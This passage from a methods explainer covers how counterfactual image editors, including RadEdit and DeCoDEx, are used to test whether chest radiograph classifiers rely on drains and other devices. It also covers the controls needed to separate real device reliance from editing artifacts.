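L_class is low when the classifier gives the opposite diagnosis, L_det is low when the detector's output for the device is unchanged, and L_perc is low when the image still resembles the original. If the classifier's gradient starts to erase a drain, L_det rises and its gradient counteracts the erasure.

The researchers tested this on two sets of CheXpert images of patients with pleural effusion and healthy people. In the first, they added a black dot to 89% of the training images with effusion and 14% of the healthy ones. In the second, 91% of the training images with effusion and 9% of the healthy ones contained real support devices. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on each set:

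| Test images | Dot set | Device set |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, with dot or device | 97% | 92.7% |
| Effusion, without | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Healthy, with dot or device | 8% | 84.9% |
| Healthy, without | 100% | 87.0% |

The first classifier was little more than a dot detector. The second was much less dependent on devices, although it missed more effusions when none was present. The researchers then changed the diagnosis with and without the detector's guidance:

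| Edit | Diagnosis changed | Detector's answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Dot set, no detector | 89.75% | 25.75% |
| Dot set, with detector | 100% | 97.75% |
| Device set, no detector | 97% | 76.25% |
| Device set, with detector | 89% | 99% |

Without the detector, most edits to the dot set added or removed the dot, as expected of a classifier that relied on it. The device edits changed the detector's output in about 24% of images. This lower figure is consistent with the classifier's weaker reliance on devices, but it may also reflect that real devices are harder to erase than a dot.

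The preservation figures for real devices need some caution because they apparently come from the same detector that guided the edits, so the edits were optimised for the measure used to judge them. The detector was also right for only 79.2% of healthy images with devices. It gives a single yes-or-no answer for each image, so an edit could remove a drain from the image of a patient who also has a central line without changing that answer.

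The dot results also show why a changed diagnosis is not evidence that a classifier uses signs of disease. The classifier labelled 92% of real healthy images with a dot as "effusion", so turning an effusion image with a dot into an ordinary healthy image with a dot should usually have left the diagnosis unchanged. Yet the guided edits changed the diagnosis every time, nearly always without changing the detector's output for the dot. The edits may have exaggerated the signs of health, or altered the dot or other pixels in ways that affected the classifier but not the detector. *DeCoDEx* reports minor changes throughout the edited images.

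Retraining gives some evidence that the guided edits contained real signs of disease. Adding 200 of them to the dot training set raised accuracy on healthy images with a dot from 8% to 53.1%, while unguided edits raised it to 16.6%. On images with effusion but no dot, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 12.1% with guided edits and fell to zero with unguided ones. With real devices, accuracy rose by about one percentage point in each of the two rare groups, which amounts to one or two of 138 test images.

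To measure how a classifier responds when the disease is missing, the editor has to work without consulting that classifier.

### How RadEdit removes a pneumothorax

*RadEdit* uses a written prompt and two masks instead. The edit mask, m_edit, marks the pneumothorax, and the keep mask, m_keep, marks the drain. Its diffusion model learned from 487,680 radiographs in three public collections. The procedure is as follows:

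1. **Make noisy copies of the original.** For each step t, the software draws fresh noise ε̃_t and computes x̂_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̃_t.
2. **Record what the model can't predict.** Working from the noisiest copy to the cleanest, the model predicts each next copy, μ̂_t. The software stores the scaled error, z_t = (x̂_{t−1} − μ̂_t)/σ_t.
3. **Start the edit from the noisiest copy.** It sets x_T = x̂_T.
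4. **Estimate the noise twice.** The model makes one estimate with the prompt, ε_cond, and one without it, ε_uncond. The software combines them as ε_t = ε_uncond + w(ε_cond − ε_uncond), with w = 15.
5. **Limit the prompt to the edit mask.** It replaces ε_t with m_edit · ε_t + (1 − m_edit) · ε_uncond.
6. **Move to the next step.** It computes x_{t−1} = μ̂_t(x_t, ε_t) + σ_t z_t, using the stored errors.
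7. **Restore the drain.** It replaces x_{t−1} with m_keep · x̂_{t−1} + (1 − m_keep) · x_{t−1}.

Steps 4 to 7 repeat until no noise remains.

The first two steps are called inversion. The stored errors carry details specific to the patient. Suppose the model predicts a value of 0.40 at one point, but the noisy copy of the original has 0.46. The software stores the difference of 0.06 in scaled form. If the prompt later changes the prediction to 0.30, adding the difference back gives 0.36. The stored errors therefore act much like u in the structural causal model described earlier.

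The weight of 15 gives the prompt a strong influence. If the two noise estimates are 0.10 and 0.12, the combined estimate is 0.10 + 15 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.40. This high weight helps to remove the pneumothorax completely, but it would distort the rest of the chest if the software applied it everywhere.

Outside both masks, the prompt has no effect, but the model can still adjust the image to blend the surrounding tissue with the edit, which prevents a visible border. Where the masks overlap, the original image remains because restoration is the last step.

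That overlap is a problem for drains, because *RadEdit* assumes correlated features mostly occupy different parts of the image, and a drain for pneumothorax often passes through the air it drains. *RadEdit* also widened both masks with a radius of 5, because the hand-drawn outlines often missed the edges. If that means 5 pixels on an image 512 pixels wide that shows 40 cm, a drain 6 pixels wide gets a protected band of 16 pixels, or 12.5 mm. Any pleural line inside the band is restored along with the drain at every step. The model also works on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels, so the protected area can't follow a thin tube exactly. A decoder then redraws the whole image from the grid, so even the drain is a close reconstruction rather than an exact copy.

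### The CANDID-PTX experiment

The researchers applied this method to CANDID-PTX, a public collection with outlines of both pneumothoraces and drains. Only about 1% of its images show a drain without a pneumothorax, including 16 of the 1,865 test images. The researchers removed the pneumothorax from images that showed both a drain and a pneumothorax, using the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal chest radiograph.

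*RadEdit* then discarded poor edits using the same kind of score as PRISM, but with a minimum of 0.2 instead of 0.1. This left 628 or 629 images (the paper gives both numbers).

Two classifiers, each trained five times, produced these average accuracies:

| Classifier | Real test images | Edited images: drain, no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
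| Classifier also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains, using SIIM-ACR | 93.7% | 81.7% |

SIIM-ACR is another public pneumothorax collection. None of the edited images should contain a pneumothorax, so the ordinary classifier's 17.9% accuracy means it gave false positives on 82.1% of them, or about 516 images. The second classifier gave false positives on 18.3%, or about 115.

This would have been hard to detect with the ordinary test set, which had only 16 real images with a drain and no pneumothorax. Even if the first classifier had misclassified all of them, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.9 percentage points.

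The false alarms show that something left in the edited images was enough for a positive result. It could be the drain, but these patients may also have had other lines or signs of recent surgery. Testers could check by erasing the drain from the edited images as well. If the average logit were 3.0 on the originals, 2.2 without the pneumothorax, and −1.0 without either, the drain would account for the last drop of 3.2, provided that erasing it changed nothing else. If the logit stayed near 2.2, the positive results would be due to another feature or a trace of the editing. Unlike accuracy, logits would also show how close each prediction was to the threshold.

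### What the second classifier rules out

The researchers included the second classifier to check whether poor editing had caused the first one's errors. If the edits had left most pneumothoraces clearly visible, a competent second classifier should have reported them too. It was right on 81.7% of the edited images, so a general failure of the editing is unlikely. Its accuracy varied between training runs (standard deviation 7.1 percentage points), but by far less than the gap of almost 64 points.

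Subtler traces of pneumothorax are harder to rule out. Suppose the second classifier detects 80% of the pneumothoraces that the editor failed to remove, and raises no false alarms. About 23% of the edits would then have failed (0.183/0.8). Even if the first classifier flagged every failed edit, it would also have flagged 77% of the successful ones. But if the second classifier detected only 30% of the leftover traces, 61% of the edits would have failed, and the first classifier might have flagged only 54% of the successful ones. It would still rely substantially on something other than the pneumothorax, but less than the headline figure suggests. A radiologist's review of the edited images would narrow this range.

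The second classifier also differed from the first in its training images, its task and its architecture, so the experiment can't show which difference made it more robust. Three other factors could have widened the gap:

- **Sensitivity.** Every edited image has the same correct answer, so a classifier that rarely reports pneumothorax will do well. The two classifiers had similar accuracy on the real test set, but accuracy doesn't show whether they missed the same share of pneumothoraces.
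- **Familiar-looking images.** *RadEdit* suggests that editing images from an unfamiliar collection makes them look more like those the diffusion model learned from. CANDID-PTX was unfamiliar to the editor, but images from the US National Institutes of Health were part of its training data, and SIIM-ACR draws on the same source. The edits may therefore have moved the images closer to what the second classifier knew.
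- **Training patients.** *RadEdit* describes its general approach as editing the original training data, and 629 images would be a third of the CANDID-PTX test set. If some came from the first classifier's training set, it could have learned to associate other details of those radiographs with pneumothorax. The paper states that its data splits did not share patients, which would rule this out if it also applies to the edited images.

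Filtering could bias the result in either direction. The network that scored the edits may associate drains with pneumothorax. If so, it might have favoured edits where the drain had faded, making both classifiers look less reliant on drains. It could also have favoured images where other features had changed along with the pneumothorax. *RadEdit* acknowledges that the filter may be biased.

A closer comparison would keep the first classifier's design and train it on CANDID-PTX images in which drains and pneumothorax are unrelated, as Weng and colleagues did with their balanced models. The COVID-19 experiment in *RadEdit* is closer to this. When the researchers erased the signs of disease, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% for a classifier trained on positive and negative images from different sources. It barely changed, from 74.4% to 76.0%, for one trained on positives and negatives from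 the same source. This supports the editing method, but the experiment involved no drains, and its keep mask covered everything outside the edit, so the keep and edit masks could not overlap.

### What the 16 real images could add

*RadEdit* does not give separate accuracies for the 16 real images with a drain and no pneumothorax, which could show whether the classifiers behave similarly without any editing. Sixteen images could be enough to confirm a large gap between the two classifiers. For example, if the ordinary classifier were right on 3 of them, its accuracy would be 19% (95% confidence interval 4% to 46%), and if the second were right on 13, its accuracy would be 81% (54% to 96%).

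It could not measure the gap precisely or show that the drains cause it, because real patients with and without drains differ in other ways. The drains may differ too. Those in the edited images came from patients with a pneumothorax, whereas some in the real images may have been draining fluid, and drains for fluid usually end lower in the chest. A classifier that responds mainly to drains near the top of the lung could then do better on the real images without relying on drains any less.

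A clear disagreement would still be informative. If the ordinary classifier were right on 12 of the 16, the confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 48% to 93%, well above the 17.9% it achieved on edited images. Testers would then have to find out whether the editing or the choice of patients explained the difference.

Larger sets of real images are hard to assemble. Kina and Petersen built test sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, each with 100 images split equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, so only about 25 images in each set showed a drain without a pneumothorax. For CheXpert, they also had to infer most of the drain labels with a network that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so some images labelled as showing a drain may not contain one.

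## How editing can mislead the test, and the controls that reveal it

A removal effect compares two images that should differ only in the device. In practice, the edit may leave part of the device behind, alter the anatomy around it and make small changes elsewhere. If these effects add up on the logit scale, the tester measures

s(x) − s(x̂) = D + A + P.

D is the effect of removing all or part of the device, A is the effect of any change to the anatomy, and P is the effect of the processing itself. Only D is evidence of device reliance. Missingness bias is part of P, and the effect of losing a pleural line hidden behind a drain is part of A.

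### Devices that survive the edit

If an edit leaves part of a device in the image, D will be too small, as probably happened when FastDiME removed drains. A device detector can check for leftovers, but it should be a different one from the detector that guided the edit, and its error rate limits what the check can show.

Kina and Petersen used a drain detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. If half of those images contained a drain, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.74 to 0.94. To build their dataset, they kept only images with detector scores in roughly the top or bottom tenth. Filtering edited images this way would be a mistake, because a half-erased drain is likely to get an intermediate score, and the tester would discard the failures that the check should find.

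Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, report a stronger detector, with its threshold set at 0.05 to avoid missing drains. On held-out images it found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time, so all its errors were false alarms. False alarms are the safer error when checking edits, because the tester will more often reject a successful removal than accept a failed one. However, the test images contained whole drains, and the detector may miss the faint stub of a partly erased drain. Testers can measure this by erasing all but a tenth or a quarter of some drains and counting how often the detector still responds.

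A detector can also respond to something other than the device, such as the effusion that Kumar and colleagues suspected in PRISM's case. Human readers can help settle such cases if they don't know which images are edited. The images they read should include edited images, originals and real radiographs that never had a device. The radiographs that never had a device show how often readers report devices that aren't there.

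### Disease that changes with the device

If an editor removes a pneumothorax along with the drain, A is positive and the model appears more reliant on drains than it is. If the test is meant to remove the disease and keep the drain, but the editor removes both, the model correctly classifies the chest as normal and the test fails to detect its reliance on the drain.

*RadEdit* documents this fault in LANCE, an editor developed for photographs that takes a written prompt but no mask. In the earlier example, LANCE removed a chest drain along with the pneumothorax, reduced the contrast and blurred the anatomy. In another example, with the prompt "No pneumothorax", it left the pneumothorax and made the drain look more like a wire. It also changed the heart, abdomen and arms so much that the two images might have come from different patients. These two examples don't show how often LANCE fails.

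The researchers measured how well each editor preserved the border of the lungs by repeating the oedema test described earlier, this time using LANCE. The more robust segmentation network's Dice score was 80.1 after editing with LANCE and 93.9 after editing with RadEdit, with the same inversion method for both. Oedema can make the lungs harder to outline, but both editors added it, so moved borders probably explain most of the gap.

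A mask can confine the edit, but only if it covers the right area. DiffEdit, another editor built for photographs, derives its mask from the difference between the model's responses to two prompts. The researchers gave it prompts that differed only in their description of the pneumothorax. They then compared its masks with outlines drawn by hand:

| How the researchers chose DiffEdit's settings | Dice score of the mask |
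|---|---|
| Tuned on a separate validation set | 18.4 |
| Tuned for each image, using the correct outline | 33.8 |

The masks often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain. Even the better score relied on information unavailable to a tester who needed an automatic mask. The researchers did not ask DiffEdit to find a drain, but the same learned association could make a drain mask spread into the pneumothorax.

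Testers can look for unwanted changes with a method from *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021), which uses a separate classifier for each label. A good edit should change the output for the target label but not for unrelated ones. After drain removal, the drain detector's output should fall, while estimates of heart size, effusion and sex should stay the same. For pneumothorax, a radiologist's reading is safer, because the pneumothorax classifier may itself rely on drains.

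### Compression, seams and generator traces

Many diffusion editors compress the radiograph, edit the compressed version and decode the result. Even if the edit changes nothing, the decoded image differs slightly from the original. For photographs, *Déjà-VAE* (2026) gives a PSNR of 28 to 37 dB for compression and decoding alone. That corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 4 to 10 grey levels out of 255, compared with the 12 that the plastic tube added in the earlier physics example.

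Compression can preserve diagnostic information. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026), classifiers trained on decoded images matched those trained on the originals across four medical collections, including MIMIC-CXR. But training let those classifiers adapt to decoded images, whereas a device test gives such images to a classifier that has never seen them. The paper also reports that fine-tuning a medical autoencoder on each target collection raised its average PSNR from 29.9 to 38.9 dB, which cuts the root-mean-square error by nearly two thirds.

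*A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) is closer to the situation in a device test, although it concerns breast images. When good autoencoders reconstructed the images, the classifier's AUROC changed by no more than 0.005, but 10% to 16% of its malignancy predictions flipped, mostly in borderline cases. A device test could therefore produce a flip rate of 12% even if the device had no effect. Diffusion reconstructions also shifted the scores towards "malignant" on average, and averaging over more images would not remove a systematic shift like this.

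Masks can also create artifacts at their borders. In *RadEdit*, DiffEdit added consolidation beside the heart but left a dark gap along the edge of the mask, because it could not change anything outside the mask. If removing a drain left a similar seam, it would follow the drain's former path and could hide a model's reliance on the drain, just as a leftover edge of the drain could.

Generated images can also contain traces that people don't notice. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, trained a simple classifier to separate real radiographs from one generator's output, then tested it on images from a different generator. It labelled 4,677 of 5,000 generated images (94%) as generated, along with 110 of 2,297 real ones (5%). It also labelled 568 of 957 real radiographs (59%) from another collection as generated, so it was partly responding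 to differences between collections, which weakens the evidence that different generators leave similar traces.

These images were generated from scratch, and a local edit may leave fewer traces. The result also doesn't show that diagnostic models respond to the traces. JPEG compression made the traces harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841, but compressing every test image could also blur the drain and the pleural line, so it is better to compare images that both contain the traces.

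### Null edits and control edits

A null edit is a pass through the editing system with the instruction to change nothing. Testers can use its output, x_null, as the baseline instead of the original:

s(x_null) − s(x̂).

Both images have now gone through the same compression and decoding, so any effect they share cancels. If the editor uses a mask, the null edit should use the same one.

A null edit, which should change nothing, is hard to define for editors guided by a prompt. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out null-edit measurements because they are ill-defined for this kind of guidance. Even a prompt that describes the original image perfectly gives a slightly different noise estimate from no prompt, and RadEdit's guidance weight of 15 would multiply that difference. Lowering the weight makes the null edit weaker than the edit it is supposed to match. Testers can run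 the null edit at both a low weight and the full weight, and report both results.

A null edit also doesn't generate any new tissue, so testers need a control edit of the same kind and size as the device edit that leaves the device unchanged. With an inpainter, they can repaint the same parallel strip of lung that serves as a matched mask in occlusion. With a prompted editor, they can remove a printed marker of similar size, if markers are unrelated to the disease in the model's training data. They should also compare how much the two edits change the pixels. If removing the drain changes the image by an average of 0.030 and the control edit changes it by only 0.010, the control probably underestimates P.

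| Baseline for the device-free image | Effects that should cancel | Effects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiograph | None | Device, anatomy, compression, seams, new texture |
| Null edit | Compression and decoding | Device, anatomy, new texture, some seams |
| Control edit | Compression, seams and new texture, on average | Device, and any anatomy that only the device edit changed |

If an edit erases a pneumothorax along with the drain, the lost pneumothorax still counts towards the removal effect in all three comparisons. A control edit can correct for this only if it erases the same amount of pneumothorax, so testers still need to check the disease separately.

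Testers can also instruct the editor to remove a device from images that never had one. Any change in the model's score then comes from the editing. This control works less well for editors guided by a device classifier, because the classifier provides little guidance when it already detects no device.

### Edits that fool the guiding classifier

An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small or patternless for a person to notice but that alter a classifier's output. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, note that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations have a related goal of changing a label while changing the image as little as possible. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the change means to a person.

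Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Take an image 224 pixels wide and high, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that raising any pixel's brightness by 1 would change the logit by 0.004, up for some pixels and down for others. Changing each pixel by only 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the logit, lowers it by

50,176 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 2.0.

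Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the logit by only about 0.009. An editor that follows the gradient can find coordinated changes whose effects add up, without altering the device.

Diffusion models make this harder but don't prevent it. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes edits that changed the output of the classifier guiding them. For most of the guiding classifiers, however, independent classifiers assigned fewer than half of the edited images to the intended class. The figure rose to about 70% with a guiding classifier that resisted adversarial changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tries to address the problem by filtering the guidance with the diffusion model's own implicit classifier.

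In a device test, this kind of failure usually hides reliance. The pacemaker classifier guiding the edits may label the pacemaker as absent while it is still visible, and the heart disease score then stays the same. Using that classifier to judge whether the edit worked is circular, because the software kept changing the image until the classifier's output changed. If the classifier labels the device as absent in 90% of the edited images but it has really gone from only 45%, a tester who corrects for failures using the first figure will report half the true effect.

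Edits therefore need an independent check. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* proposes an oracle score, which is the share of edits that both the original classifier and a separately trained one assign to the intended class. The score assumes that adversarial changes rarely fool two different models, which is more plausible if the second model has a different design and different training images. A low score may come from the second classifier's errors instead of failed edits.

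### Realistic images with unrequested disease

An edited radiograph can look realistic and still be useless as a counterfactual if the editor also made unwanted changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen, although it adds diseases rather than devices. It combines an existing radiograph generator with a general image editor to modify real images.

They started with 100 radiographs that had no reported abnormality and added eight different findings to each. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, each assessed 400 of the 800 images. The readers judged 745 images (93%) to be realistic. Yet they saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. An enlarged heart often accompanies oedema, but that doesn't explain why it appeared with a lung mass or a hernia.

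Cooke and colleagues included no real images in the reader study, and acknowledge that this may have made the results look better than they should. The 93% is hard to interpret without them. If readers would also have called 7% of real radiographs artificial, the generated ones were as convincing as real ones, but if they would have called none artificial, they could recognise at least some of the edits. The figures for enlarged hearts have the same problem, because readers might also have judged some hearts in the original images to be enlarged.

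In the shortcut test that followed, Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time and found that four public models raised their scores for other diseases too. They interpret this as evidence of shortcuts, but the unrequested changes may explain some of it. If RoentMod enlarged the heart while adding a mass, a higher cardiomegaly score may be correct. Cooke and colleagues partly address this by comparing the scores with how often the readers had seen each disease. But they used the original radiographs as the baseline, so part of the rise may come from running the images through the generator. They also warn that edited images may contain subtle changes that readers can't see.

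### Controls for a spatially gated editor

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, from October 2026, evaluates an editor more carefully. This editor also adds and removes diseases, not devices. It generates an image with the learned gate described earlier, then copies the original pixels back outside a mask. A simpler system that relied only on copying the pixels back might have worked just as well, so the researchers trained one, called the composition-only control, with the same data and computing budget.

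They counted an edit as valid if it made the requested change, made no unrequested one and had no obvious defects:

| Editor | Valid edits | Requested change made | Unrequested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and copying | 93.5% | 97.4% | 0.8% |
| Copying only | 91.8% | 96.3% | 1.4% |
| RadEdit | 82.7% | 92.0% | 7.0% |
| PRISM | 78.3% | 93.2% | 9.0% |

The editor kept most of its advantage over RadEdit and PRISM without the gate, which added only 1.7 percentage points. The researchers ran RadEdit and PRISM themselves on images from MIMIC-CXR, the source of their editor's training data, so the comparison may favour it.

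The 2,400 requested edits came from 1,200 patients. Two edits of the same patient's radiograph are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than edits of two different patients' radiographs. To allow for this, the researchers drew 1,200 patients at random with replacement, kept all the edits for each, and recalculated the difference. They repeated this 5,000 times and obtained a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. A device test also needs to resample by patient if some patients have several radiographs, because the same pacemaker appears in all of them.

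They also asked two readers who did not know which editor had made each image to assess 240 of the requests. In the final assessment, 93.3% of the full editor's images were valid, compared with 91.7% for copying only and 82.1% for RadEdit, close to the results on the full set. The readers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the full editor. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, which matters because two readers who each call 93% of images valid would agree on 87% by chance alone. But the sample is too small to confirm the gate's benefit, because the full editor had only four more valid images than the copying-only control.

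The paper also explains why testers should not judge how well an edit preserves the image by measuring error outside the editor's own mask. The software copies those pixels from the original, so the error there is zero even if the mask is in the wrong place. The researchers instead defined protected regions independently of the mask. Copying reduced the average error in these regions from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a scale from 0 to 1.

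The editor kept the devices in 476 of the 480 images where it should have. That is encouraging for tests that remove a disease and leave the device, but it doesn't show that the editor could remove a drain.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, offer a general way to judge an editor without knowing the true counterfactual. They treat it as a function f̂(x, pa, pa*), where x is the image, pa is its current attributes and pa* is the requested ones. A perfect editor has three properties:

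- **Composition:** requesting the current attributes returns the original image. The error is the distance between x and f̂(x, pa, pa). (This is unrelated to the composition-only control above, where the word refers to combining two images.)
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back returns the original. The error is the distance between x and f̂(f̂(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa).
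- **Effectiveness:** the edited image has the requested attributes. A separate classifier or a program estimates them.

Composition measures how much a null edit changes the pixels. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) repeats the null edit several times, as Monteiro and colleagues suggest, to make systematic damage easier to see. If each pass removes 10% of a pleural line's contrast, one pass may look harmless, but ten leave only about 35%. To correct a removal effect, though, testers should use the change in the classifier's score after a single null edit, because removing the device also takes only one pass.

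An editor can do well on composition and reversibility by barely changing anything. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original would have a perfect score on both. The following invented example compares an editor that dims a drain by 5% with one that usually erases it:

| Editor | Composition error | Reversibility error | No drain found by an independent detector |
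|---|---|---|---|
| Dims the drain by 5% | 0 | 0.0003 | 2% |
| Erases the drain | 0.010 | 0.028 | 90% |

The drain covers 1.3% of the image and is 0.50 brighter than the lung. Dimming it by 5% changes those pixels by 0.025. Even if the editor restores none of the lost brightness, the error averaged over the whole image is only 0.0003. The second editor has larger errors because it compresses the image and redraws the drain in a different place, but it is the only one useful for a device test.

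The gated editor shows the same pattern. A version trained without the objective that rewards the requested change had the lowest error in the protected regions, 0.0071, but only 77.8% of its edits were valid.

Reversibility can be misleading even when the editor is good. The second step, which restores the drain, receives only the edited image and the attributes. If the drain is completely gone, the edited image contains no information about its exact path, so the editor can put it back in the same place only by luck. Near-perfect restoration would suggest that the edited image still contains a trace of the drain. Monteiro and colleagues note that it is often hard to know whether a change should be reversible.

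The measured effectiveness of an edit depends on the classifier used to assess it. Monteiro and colleagues warn that this classifier may use shortcuts when attributes occur together, and they suggest resampling its training data so that the attributes become independent. For drains and pneumothorax, this requires images with both, with only a drain, with only a pneumothorax, and with neither.

### A corrected estimate

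The following numbers are invented. Suppose that removing a drain lowers a model's pneumothorax score by an average of 0.18, and a matched control edit lowers it by 0.07. The difference is 0.11. Suppose also that the drain has gone completely in 80% of the edited images and that failed removals have no device effect. If D is the average effect of a successful removal, then

0.18 = 0.07 + 0.80 × D,

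so D = 0.11/0.80, or about 0.14. This rests on several assumptions:

- **The control edit matches the processing effect of the removal.** If the true processing effect is 0.04 instead of 0.07, D is about 0.18.
- **The effects add up.** This is more plausible for logits than for scores.
- **Removal doesn't change the disease.** If it also erases the pleural line in 10% of images and lowers the score by 0.30 each time, 0.03 of the difference has nothing to do with the drain. D is then 0.10.
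- **The success rate is correct.** Suppose the detector misses 30% of leftover drains and gives no false alarms. An apparent success rate of 80% then means a true rate of 71%, and D is about 0.15.
- **Failed removals have no device effect.** If they have half the full effect, D is about 0.12.
- **The model relies on drains equally in both groups of images.** Otherwise, 0.14 describes only the images in which removal succeeded. Large, conspicuous drains may be both harder to erase and more influential.

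The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.17, dividing by a success rate of 0.80 widens it to 0.06 to 0.21, even if that rate is known exactly. A success rate of 0.10 would make every error in the difference ten times as large, so it would be better to improve the editor than to rely on the correction. Testers should report the uncorrected change, the control result, the success rate and the corrected change.

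### Several tests on one classifier

The tests fail in different ways, so it is useful to run more than one on the same classifier. Weng and colleagues did this with their deliberately biased models. The fall in AUROC on balanced data, the removal effect and the insertion effect agreed for pacemakers. For drains, the removal effect was small and did not match the other two.

Zhao and colleagues combined statistics on drain dependence with heatmaps for a pneumothorax classifier, but did not edit any images. After a clinician identified drains as a likely shortcut, a coding agent developed a classifier designed to rely on them less. The partial correlation they used to measure dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives in images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. In images without drains, the AUROC rose from 0.817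 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR and from 0.701 to 0.898 on radiographs from a hospital in Nagoya.

The heatmaps are consistent with this result. On SIIM-ACR, the hottest point fell on the pneumothorax 17.8 times as often as expected by chance. If a typical pneumothorax covered 2% of the image, that would be a hit rate of about 36%. However, Zhao and colleagues compared these heatmaps with those of other models but not the original classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that the heat moved away from drains.

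The same drain detector supplied labels for training the new classifier and for measuring its dependence on drains. If the detector consistently missed one type of drain, the classifier could still rely on that type with little effect on the statistics. A direct test would be to erase hand-labelled drains, make matched control edits, and score the images with both the original and the new classifier.
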